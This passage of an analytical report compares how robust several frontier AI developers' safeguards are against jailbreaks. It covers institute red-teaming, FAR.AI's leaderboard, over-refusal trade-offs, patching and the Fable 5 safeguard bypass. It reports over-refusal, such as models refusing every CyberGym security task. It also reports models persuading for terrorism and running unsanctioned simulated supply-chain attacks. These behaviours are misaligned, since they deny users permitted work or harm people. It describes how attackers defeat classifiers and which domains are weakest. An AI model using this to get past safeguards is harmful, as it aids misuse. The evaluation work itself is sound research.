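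The institutes also don't share a standard method. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both submitted models to UK AISI but objected to the lack of standardisation between it and CAISI. Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common framework for judging how severe a jailbreak is, but this would not help testers agree on how to count the hours they spent finding one.

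### Results for named models

UK AISI names no models or companies in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and says it doesn't intend the results as a comparison of developers. The New York Times, whose article The Star carried, also agreed to withhold the name of a system that gave the team a recipe for a lethal mixture. Withholding names is sensible, because criminals could use a table with names to choose which model to try first.

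Without knowing which models were tested, outsiders can't check the times against other rankings. The 30-minute model might have done badly in FAR.AI's or Gray Swan's tests, which would strengthen both results, or well, which would cast doubt on them. Readers also can't tell whether the developer has since replaced it.

The public learns which developer's model an institute tested when the developer reports the institute's findings in a system card, the document that describes how the developer tested the model. OpenAI reported such findings twice in 2026, and neither result was favorable to the company.

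OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that took UK AISI six hours of expert work to develop. The jailbreak produced forbidden content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error.

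UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, which was released in July, over several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that family, is also one of the two models against which FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak. The results are compatible because FAR.AI used static attacks through the ordinary interface, while UK AISI could revise its attacks as it read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy. FAR.AI also tested the released version, after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks reported before launch. A zero on the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that a model can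 resist experts with inside knowledge for long, and skilled attackers without that knowledge might also succeed.

The seven hours of 2025 came from a test on biology and the six hours for GPT-5.5 from a later test on cyberattacks, by which time the team may have had better tools. The shorter time therefore doesn't show that safeguards had got worse.

In September, OpenAI reported that four private organisations had tested GPT-6 Astra for jailbreaks and that none had found one that met its severity criteria. OpenAI mentions no government institute in its account of the jailbreak testing. UK AISI tested Astra for a different problem and found that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The private testers' results can't replace a UK AISI jailbreak test, because a different team with different methods might have found a jailbreak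 that they missed.

### Which developers cooperate, and what it does to their scores

Developers choose whether to cooperate with the institutes. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and says both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Institute staff have also tested models with Google DeepMind's cooperation, and in May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. As MeriTalk reports, Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with the American institute, CAISI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

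Signing an agreement is a much smaller commitment than sharing classifier scores and prototypes. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described giving this deeper access, with repeated rounds of attack and repair.

After cooperation of this kind, later test results partly reflect the institute's work. Suppose two developers have equally good safeguards and equal budgets, but only one invites an institute to test its model. The institute finds a dozen weaknesses, which the developer repairs. When an independent tester then attacks both models, the cooperating developer's model will probably do better. Its customers are safer, and its engineers did work on the repairs. But government staff did much of the searching, so the gap in results overstates the difference in what the two companies spent.

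Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers most closely involved with the institutes, also ranked as the top two of the four developers in FAR.AI's test. This is only weak evidence that cooperation is linked to robustness, because it would happen by chance one time in six. If there is a link, the institutes' findings may have made the models more robust, or companies that already took safeguards seriously may have been more willing to invite outside attackers. In the second case, cooperation reflects the developer's priorities and doesn't distort its score.

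Cooperating with government institutes can also make a developer look worse. OpenAI's system cards record that UK AISI jailbroke its models within hours, while a developer that refuses such tests has no similar failure to disclose. Ranking companies by the number of jailbreaks institutes have publicly reported would therefore penalise those that opened their systems and published the results.

The institutes' choice of subject may have contributed to the contrast between five hours and ten minutes. UK AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI concentrated on biological misuse, so those safeguards went through repeated expert attacks and repairs. UK AISI hasn't named the model in the contrast, so it may not have gone through this process. If it did, the team that measured how long its safeguards took to break had also helped strengthen them against biological misuse.

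## Developers' own documents: what they forbid, guard and report

If a tester considers a request harmful but the developer's policy allows it, the attack success rate (ASR) counts their disagreement as a broken safeguard.

Differences in what developers forbid can greatly change a model's attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a test contains 100 requests. Developer A forbids help with all of them, while Developer B forbids help with 80, and its model answers the other 20 whenever anyone asks. If attacks succeed on 5% of the requests each developer forbids, A's ASR is 5%. B's is 24%, from four real failures and 20 permitted answers, even though its safeguards are as strong as A's.

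### Ten prompts about politics

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, which were meant to violate the usage policies of major providers. Even without an attack, Llama 2 7B answered 31% of them and Vicuna 7B answered 52%. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% or more. One of the adult-content prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which doesn't violate any of those policies under any reasonable reading.

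Chu's team also reported that attacks in the category "political activities" succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in that category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and clearly would not have broken it for two. OpenAI banned campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups, but most of the prompts were only questions about whether the model could do such things, and named no candidate or audience. Asked for persuasive phone scripts, Llama 3 produced a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. It refused the one prompt where complying would clearly have broken the policy. A model that always refused that prompt and answered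 the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90% in this category.

### What developers forbid in writing

Policies also differ between companies and change over time. One of the two harmless prompts asked for help with a high volume of social media posts promoting the user's own political campaign. Llama 3 asked for details, which broke no rule. If another model wrote the posts, whether it broke a rule could depend on its developer's policy at the time.

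OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* now prohibit campaign messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so the posts would break OpenAI's rules. They would also have broken the rules Anthropic had in June 2024, which banned promoting any candidate, party or position. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced that blanket ban with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, forbids impersonating candidates, misleading voters and sending them automated messages that hide their artificial origin. Truthful posts from a real campaign would be acceptable, so a tester who counted them as harmful would penalise Claude for an answer that Anthropic now permits.

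Developers' rules also differ on sexual content. Anthropic forbids all sexually explicit material, including erotic chats. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibit sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content. An erotic story about consenting adults clearly breaks Anthropic's rule but does not obviously break OpenAI's.

Developers agree much more closely about weapons. OpenAI prohibits using its products to develop, procure or use weapons, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic does too, and also bars using its products to make a biological agent more lethal or transmissible. SpaceXAI reports in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* that it gives priority to refusing help with the same four kinds of weapon.

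SpaceXAI's description of its refusal training suggests that Grok's results may partly reflect a difference in policy. The company trains Grok to refuse requests that show "clear intent" to cause severe harm or commit crimes. When Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.5 without any attack, all 15 requests that it answered came from the technical half of FAR.AI's set, whose requests don't state a harmful aim. We would expect this pattern from a model trained to refuse on the basis of stated intent.

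But this can't explain Grok's universal jailbreaks. Only 36 of the 72 requests in a domain were technical, so every attack that reached the threshold of 54 worked on at least 18 requests that stated a harmful aim. Grok had always refused those requests when no attack was used.

### What developers guard

Writing a ban takes little effort, whereas running a classifier on every request costs money and annoys some customers. The requests a developer blocks in practice are therefore better evidence of its priorities than its written bans. The table gives Timm and colleagues' full figures for plain harmful requests blocked before the model began to answer, with the two halves of the request set combined.

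| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

All four developers guard biology heavily. OpenAI guards cyber almost as heavily, while Google and SpaceXAI blocked no plain cyber requests at this stage. These differences show where each developer has placed one layer of defence, not how strong the whole system is. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost no plain chemistry requests at this stage, yet FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak against it in chemistry, so other layers must have stopped the attacks. Grok blocked 39% of the plain chemistry requests, but chemistry was its cheapest domain to jailbreak by the estimate that allows for near-copies.

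### Anthropic's four classes of cyber request

Policy and robustness are hardest to separate in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed list of what the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should and should not block.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development | Block |
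| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, escalating privileges | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, applying patches, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

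Anthropic's usage policy permits security research on systems whose owner has authorised it, but its classifiers block much of this work because they can't verify who has permission. Anthropic says a block doesn't necessarily mean the user broke the policy, and it lets security professionals apply for adjusted safeguards. A tester could therefore count a successful penetration-testing request as a jailbreak because it got past a classifier, or as legitimate help because the policy allows it.

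One of Anthropic's boundaries also depends on what its competitors' models can do. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but wants it to find those they can. Its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks also takes into account what other tools can find. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new and the severity is zero. Both cases would count as successful attacks on a fixed set of test requests.

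SpaceXAI draws the line elsewhere, and on its own test the usual ranking reverses. The company's internal HackerBench includes harmful, borderline and dual-use requests that it thinks a model should refuse. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives these rates of compliance:

| Model | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% |
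| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which tied for first in FAR.AI's test, comes last in SpaceXAI's comparison. An earlier version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* labelled the figures for Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Opus "harmful compliance", but SpaceXAI later changed the label to "harmful/dual-use compliance". The new label makes GPT-5.6 Sol's result much less alarming, because OpenAI may well want its model to answer many dual-use requests. SpaceXAI doesn't report dual-use and clearly malicious requests separately, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from OpenAI's policy on dual-use requests.

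Anthropic's comparison of models under prompt injection also ranked its own models first. Neither result implies dishonesty, because a developer naturally tests for the problems it has thought of and has probably trained its models to handle them.

### Harmful persuasion without a jailbreak

FAR.AI's persuasion research nearly separates willingness from robustness, because it uses no jailbreaks. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) instructed each model to persuade simulated users of statements ranging from harmless opinions to support for terrorism, torture and child sexual abuse. They measured how often the model tried, not whether it would succeed.

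On the clearly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro tried almost every time, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two sentences in the instructions described the exercise as a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, which might count as mild pressure. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75% of the time.

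The evidence suggests that Google did not deliberately allow such requests. Attempt rates rose and fell sharply between successive Gemini releases, with no overall trend, and Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model of the same generation, did better than Gemini 3 Pro. Rates also varied with the reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro made the attempt about 90% of the time at low reasoning, the setting behind the headline result, and about 25% at high. A company is unlikely to permit recruitment for terrorism only at the low setting.

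Google also had reason to know about the problem. FAR.AI had disclosed its earlier results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer models from all three then made far fewer attempts, with rates falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. Google's own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro recorded a greater tendency to manipulate than in earlier models. A developer that reduces a fault in one model and reintroduces it in the next seems not to have kept testing for it. Kowal and colleagues similarly conclude that keeping these rates low takes a concerted effort in training and evaluation.

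On more contested topics, the developers barely differed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. A persuasion test could therefore show a large gap between Google and the other two developers, or almost none, depending on how many of its topics were extreme.

The study also shows that a refusal rate for one kind of request is a poor guide to the rate for another. Kowal and colleagues note that leading models refuse virtually every direct request for help with a crime, but many of the same models would readily try to persuade someone else to commit it.

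### Over-refusal as the price of a low ASR

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it would like to answer, and calls this a "safety margin". A request must look very clearly safe to get past the classifier, which therefore stops more disguised attacks but also more requests from honest customers. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, as it describes in a post about the model's return to service. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that US restrictions on foreign users had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026.

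Two hypothetical models show why an attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate. Each receives 1,000 attacks and 1,000 legitimate requests about biology.

| | Successful attacks | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 (2%) | 50 (5%) |
| Model B | 20 (2%) | 400 (40%) |

A's developer has a much better classifier, though an ASR table would show a tie. The difference appears when both classifiers block the same share of legitimate requests. Suppose each classifier gives every request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold, and the scores of attacks and of legitimate requests follow bell curves of equal width. If B's developer raised the threshold until its classifier blocked only 5% of legitimate requests, about 25% of attacks would get through, compared with 2% for A. If A's developer instead lowered its threshold until its classifier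 blocked 40% of legitimate requests, A's ASR would fall to about 0.03%.

B's developer may have achieved its low ASR through restrictions that frustrate customers instead of through engineering. Its willingness to lose business could still show that it cares about safety, but that would be a different kind of commitment from building a better classifier, and we can't tell from an ASR which one we are looking at.

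Real models can differ in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) reported tests with combined text and images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time, but GPT-4o avoided over-refusal in only 48% of cases and GPT-4.5 in 31%. o1 scored 96% on both measures. Ranking the three by unsafe answers alone would put o1 last, although it scored only three points lower on that measure and answered legitimate requests at least twice as often as the other two.

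Refusals can severely hinder security work. SpaceXAI ran several models on CyberGym, which asks an agent to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 and other Anthropic models refused every task, so SpaceXAI gave Opus a score of 0.0% in its first model card. The revised card uses Anthropic's own result without safeguards, 78.1%. A defender checking whether a known flaw affected their software could not have used that ability. However, Anthropic's published classes list exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block, so a refusal of this kind can be deliberate.

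A developer can make blocking less disruptive for customers by passing a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Customers still get some help, and an attacker gets less than the stronger model could have given. This makes the attack success rate harder to interpret, because some of the test responses come from a model other than the one named in the table. A judge that checks only whether the response complied would score a weak answer the same as an expert one.

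### Grok's 0.73% and FAR.AI's result

Developers also publish their own attack success rates. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5, when under attack, complied with 0.73% of the prompts it should refuse, and describes the model as robust. FAR.AI tested the same model and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

Both results can be correct, partly because an average hides rare but powerful attacks. Suppose a company tries 1,000 attacks on the same set of requests. Nine attacks each work on 80% of the requests, and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.72%, but an attacker who knows any of the nine can get an answer to most requests.

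This partly reconciles the two results. A universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five equally large domains, which is at least 15% of all requests. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 attacks, so the average success rate of those attacks was at least 0.9%, not far above SpaceXAI's figure. The true average is probably higher, since many other attacks will have worked on some requests. But 385 of the expert's 500 attacks were universal jailbreaks, so their average success rate was at least 11.5%, about 16 times SpaceXAI's figure. Averaging can't explain a gap that large, so the expert's attacks must have been much stronger than those in SpaceXAI's test, or the tests must have differed in some other important way.

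SpaceXAI's attacks seem to have been weak, judging by its own numbers. Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of harmful requests under attack, but with 1.1% in a separate test without jailbreaks. The two tests may use different requests, so this comparison proves little by itself. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published before the company changed its name, shows the same pattern more clearly. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests without a jailbreak and 2% with one. With reasoning off, the rates were 5% and 0%.

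A jailbreak has failed if it makes a model less likely to answer. xAI may be testing with attacks that its models and filters have already learned to detect, so that the familiar wording reveals the user's intent. *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (xAI, 2026) describes an internal set of single-message jailbreak templates. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI describes a broader, continuously updated set that includes attacks spread over several messages. Grok was less likely to detect FAR.AI's attacks, which were mostly reworked versions of published ones.

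SpaceXAI and FAR.AI may also have tested Grok with different filters. SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with filters for severe harms, including controls for cyber requests, and specifies in the Grok 4.6 card that such filters run on some of its services. FAR.AI used the API, where SpaceXAI's system blocked none of the plain cyber requests before the model began to answer. If SpaceXAI ran its jailbreak test with more filters on, it tested a better-protected product than FAR.AI did.

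SpaceXAI's own test results conflict on whether Grok is improving. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, compliance fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on the company's standard jailbreaks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. The first result alone would suggest that the model had become 18 times as robust.

A self-reported attack success rate can be accurate but useless for comparing developers. It is more informative when the developer uses the same test on successive models, and when outsiders can run that test too.

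### Which gaps policy can explain

Differences in policy are a plausible explanation for gaps between developers' jailbreak results on political campaigning, sexual content and dual-use cyber requests, where their rules or safeguards visibly differ. They are also a plausible explanation for gaps on specialised advice, one of the categories in which Cisco's single-message attacks succeeded most often. OpenAI restricts tailored legal or medical advice, while Anthropic allows it if a qualified person reviews it and the recipient knows that AI was involved. Testers who include these subjects should report those results separately and check every request against each developer's policy at the time of the test.

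It is a poor explanation for gaps on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, or on clearly malicious cyberattacks. The developers whose rules are quoted above prohibit help with these in similar terms, and all four models in FAR.AI's test refused nearly all such requests when no attack was used. The models also classified the requests as harmful, but this is weaker evidence because a model's classifications may differ from its developer's rules. When a model refuses a plain request but answers it under attack, the attack has defeated a safeguard that the developer evidently intended.

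Extreme persuasion needs a third explanation, since Gemini 3 Pro complied without any attack and Google seems not to have wanted it to. A jailbreak test would not have revealed the cause, because the model rarely refused even without a jailbreak.

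## Model age and the speed of patching

Developers release new models every few months and keep changing the safeguards on existing ones, so a jailbreak test measures each service only as it was during one week. A developer might rank low because the test came just before an upgrade, or high because it had just repaired the weakness the tester was about to try. FAR.AI's comparison is a good check on both possibilities. It includes earlier versions from three of the four developers, and one of the two models that withstood every attack had returned to service with repaired safeguards less than two weeks before the test.

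### Release dates and earlier versions

Timm and colleagues ran their tests in two rounds. The table shows when each model became available and when FAR.AI tested it in 2026.

| Model | Available to the public | FAR.AI's test week |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 29 June |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By mid-June | 29 June |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before the first round | 29 June |
| Grok 4.3 | Before the first round | 29 June |
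| Claude Fable 5 | 9 to 12 June, and again from 1 July | 13 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 13 July |
| Grok 4.5 | Between the two rounds | 13 July |

Age can't explain why Grok 4.5 came last, because it was one of the newest models in the comparison. Grok 4.3 was still SpaceXAI's latest model in the first round, so Grok 4.5 was at most about three weeks old when FAR.AI tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as new and had no universal jailbreaks.

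The fairest comparison for Gemini 3.1 Pro is with the models FAR.AI tested in the same week. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in any domain, with either the random or the expert attacks, although GPT-5.5 had been out since April. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore have ranked above Google and SpaceXAI even if FAR.AI had stopped after the first round.

The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more against Grok 4.5 overall. FAR.AI let Grok 4.5 write longer answers, but fewer than 0.1% of answers may have been cut short by Grok 4.3's lower limit, so the limit can't account for the difference.

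The age of a developer's safeguards seems to matter more than the age of its model. Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI its layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies had therefore been revising these systems for a year or more when FAR.AI tested their models. FAR.AI's Gleave said on The Cognitive Revolution that safeguards need roughly a year of testing and revision to become reasonably robust, and that every developer began with biology. Grok's results fit this pattern, since it improved only in biology.

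### A newer model that was easier to break

New releases can also be less robust than the models they replace. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares three Anthropic models using HackAgent, an open-source program in which one AI model writes attacks on another. The study tested each model on 7,826 harmful requests under two kinds of attack, an adaptive search and a single persuasive rewording, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

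| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate among replies, adaptive search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success rate among replies, persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the weakest, with three times Fable 5's attack success rate. The lower rows suggest two reasons. Under adaptive search, Fable 5 did better than the others mostly because it didn't reply to so many of the attempts. When it did reply, the search succeeded about as often as against Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, Fable 5.1 was far weaker, even counting only the attempts each model answered.

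An empty reply still protects the public, so the first row is the right measure of how well each service resisted these attacks. The other rows help explain the change between releases. A developer that wants to block fewer legitimate requests may let its next model answer more often, which will raise the attack success rate even if the model's own training hasn't become worse.

Franco's study attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the other models, using attacks written by a newer model. This weakens the comparison, because a better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look less robust than it is. Franco replies that a better attacker should have raised success rates everywhere, yet adaptive search worked only about half as often on child-safety requests against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The change of attacker is therefore unlikely to explain all the differences in the results, but Franco treats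 only the direction of the change as reliable and has not rerun the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

Fable 5 was the most robust under every voting rule. The order of the other two models depends on how many of the five votes are required. If two were enough, Opus 4.8 would be very slightly weaker than Fable 5.1.

Some of the answers in Franco's test may also have come from a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers tried to evaluate Fable 5 in June, it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 also passed prompts to Opus 4.8 in Franco's test, some of the successful jailbreaks counted against it were jailbreaks of the older model, and Fable 5 was more robust than its score suggests.

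The decline was also uneven. Fable 5.1's worst result was on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. In cybersecurity, 1.2% succeeded, compared with 9.2% for Opus 4.8 and 0.3% for Fable 5. The study has no separate category for chemical or biological weapons, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 would do worse than Fable 5 in most of the domains FAR.AI tested.

### Differences within and between developers

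If one developer's releases differ by a factor of three, a threefold gap between two developers might only mean that the tester happened to pick a strong release from one and a weak release from the other. We should compare the gap between developers with the usual spread among each developer's models.

In Anthropic's prompt injection test, described above, attack success rates varied by a factor of two or three within each of the Claude and GPT families, but the weakest Claude model was still more than three times as robust as the strongest GPT model. Anthropic's choice of releases can't explain a gap this large, although its choice of attacks may have affected it.

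The contrast is sharper in FAR.AI's test, where both Claude models and both GPT models scored zero, while both Grok models had many universal jailbreaks. The test included only one Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google's releases have varied a lot in other tests. Attacks collected in Gray Swan's injection contest worked far less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro was much more willing to argue for terrorism and other extreme causes. A single release is therefore a poorer guide to Google than to the other three developers, and testing a second Gemini model would have strengthened FAR.AI's evidence about Google.

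Two models can also differ greatly when only one has a new kind of safeguard. In the jailbreak times Davies reports, the gap between two models released six months apart is larger than the gap between two developers. A tester who compared a model one company released before adding such a safeguard with a model another company released after adding one would have seen what looked like a deep difference between the companies, even if the slower one was about to catch up.

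### How patching can create a gap

A patch is a change made after release to stop a known jailbreak. Suppose two developers launch equally robust models on the same day, and someone immediately publishes a jailbreak that works on 80% of harmful requests against both. Developer A patches it after two weeks and developer B after eight. A tester who tries this jailbreak after four weeks will report an attack success rate of zero for A and 80% for B. The same test would have given both developers 80% after one week and zero after ten.

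The gap at four weeks was real. Anyone could have misused B's model that week, and A's model exposed customers and the public for a quarter as long as B's did. But the gap does not mean that A had built a much more robust model, because the two were equally easy to break on the day they launched.

In practice, people keep finding new jailbreaks. Suppose they find one for each model every four weeks on average, at random times, and that each patch stops only the jailbreak it was made for. If a developer takes T weeks to patch each one, an average of T/4 jailbreaks will be working at any moment, and the chance that at least one is working is

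1 − e^(−T/4)

This gives 39% for A and 86% for B. A tester who knows every current jailbreak and tests both models once has about a 52% chance of finding only B broken, a 34% chance of finding both broken, and a 5% chance of finding only A broken, which would make B, the slower developer, look better. One test is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a developer patches, even when one developer takes two weeks and the other takes eight.

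The average number of working jailbreaks depends on how often people discover them multiplied by how long the developer takes to patch them. If people break one model half as often as another, but its developer takes twice as long to patch it, both models will have the same average. A single test therefore can't distinguish a developer with a sturdier model from one that patches faster.

FAR.AI reworked published attacks instead of copying them, so a developer that had patched its model to block only the best-known prompts would have gained little. To stop the reworked attacks, it would have needed a patch that covers a whole family of attacks, and a patch that broad is hard to distinguish from a good safeguard.

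The published results may have gone out of date quickly. Timm and colleagues gave the developers an unredacted report before publication, partly to help them improve their security, and privately sent the affected companies full transcripts of successful attacks. FAR.AI launched the leaderboard on 29 July, about two weeks after the second round of tests. Google and SpaceXAI could have patched some of the weaknesses by then. Patches couldn't have changed the published ranking, since the tests were over, but someone who repeated the attacks in August might have found fewer that worked.

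### When the test changes instead of the model

A score can also improve when nobody has patched anything. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) gave the same model 70.28, a rise that readers could mistake for the effect of a patch.

The score of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zai, rose from 46.58 to 74.65 between the same two updates. As with F5 Labs' scores for Qwen3.5, a change in the test is a more likely cause than a patch, so much of Grok's improvement may also have come from the test.

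Testers could keep a copy of an open-weight model on their own computers and run it in every round. Because the copy would stay the same, a change in its score would mean that the attacks or the judge had changed. Testers could then be more confident that any further change in a commercial model's score came from its developer.

Comparisons within one update avoid this problem. In F5 Labs' August update, Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, well below Grok 4.3 and lower than any other model on the leaderboard. This matches FAR.AI's finding that SpaceXAI's newer model wasn't more robust overall.

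### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented patch was to Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that tied for first place in FAR.AI's test. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using that ability.

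Researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of Amazon's report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls. These required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

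There is a reasonable case for the government's decision. Within three days of launch, outsiders had bypassed the safeguards that kept the public from using the model as an exceptionally capable hacking tool. Nobody yet knew how much more someone could get from the method by spending weeks on it. The government could lift an export control later if the danger turned out to be small, but nobody could take back an exploit that a hostile state had already written with the model. Schneier on Security also treated the bypass as a serious failure of the guardrails that were supposed to prevent cyberattacks.

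Anthropic argues that the method didn't release anything dangerous. It reports that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On this account, Amazon had unlocked behaviour within Anthropic's precautionary safety margin, but not the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusual. The security expert Kate Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), went further and argued that the export controls harmed American cyber defence.

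These positions address different questions. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the same method might have produced. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, while its most capable models were off the market. The government had to decide before anyone had run these tests. An order can be reasonable when it is issued even if later tests show that the danger was small. Whether this one should have lasted as long as it did is a separate question.

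Anthropic considered the bypass minor but trained a new classifier to stop it. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same figure. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only this method, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists others. The fix also made Fable 5 block more legitimate coding requests.

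Researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald reports that CAISI approved the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls. It quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The approval fits either account of the danger, because the government may have concluded that the repair removed a serious risk or that the risk had been small all along.

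The US government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted export controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

### What the repair did to Fable 5's score

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, about twelve days after it came back. The zero on the leaderboard is therefore a result for the repaired model, tested when Anthropic had more reason than ever to watch for new jailbreaks. This raises the question of whether the repair produced the zero.

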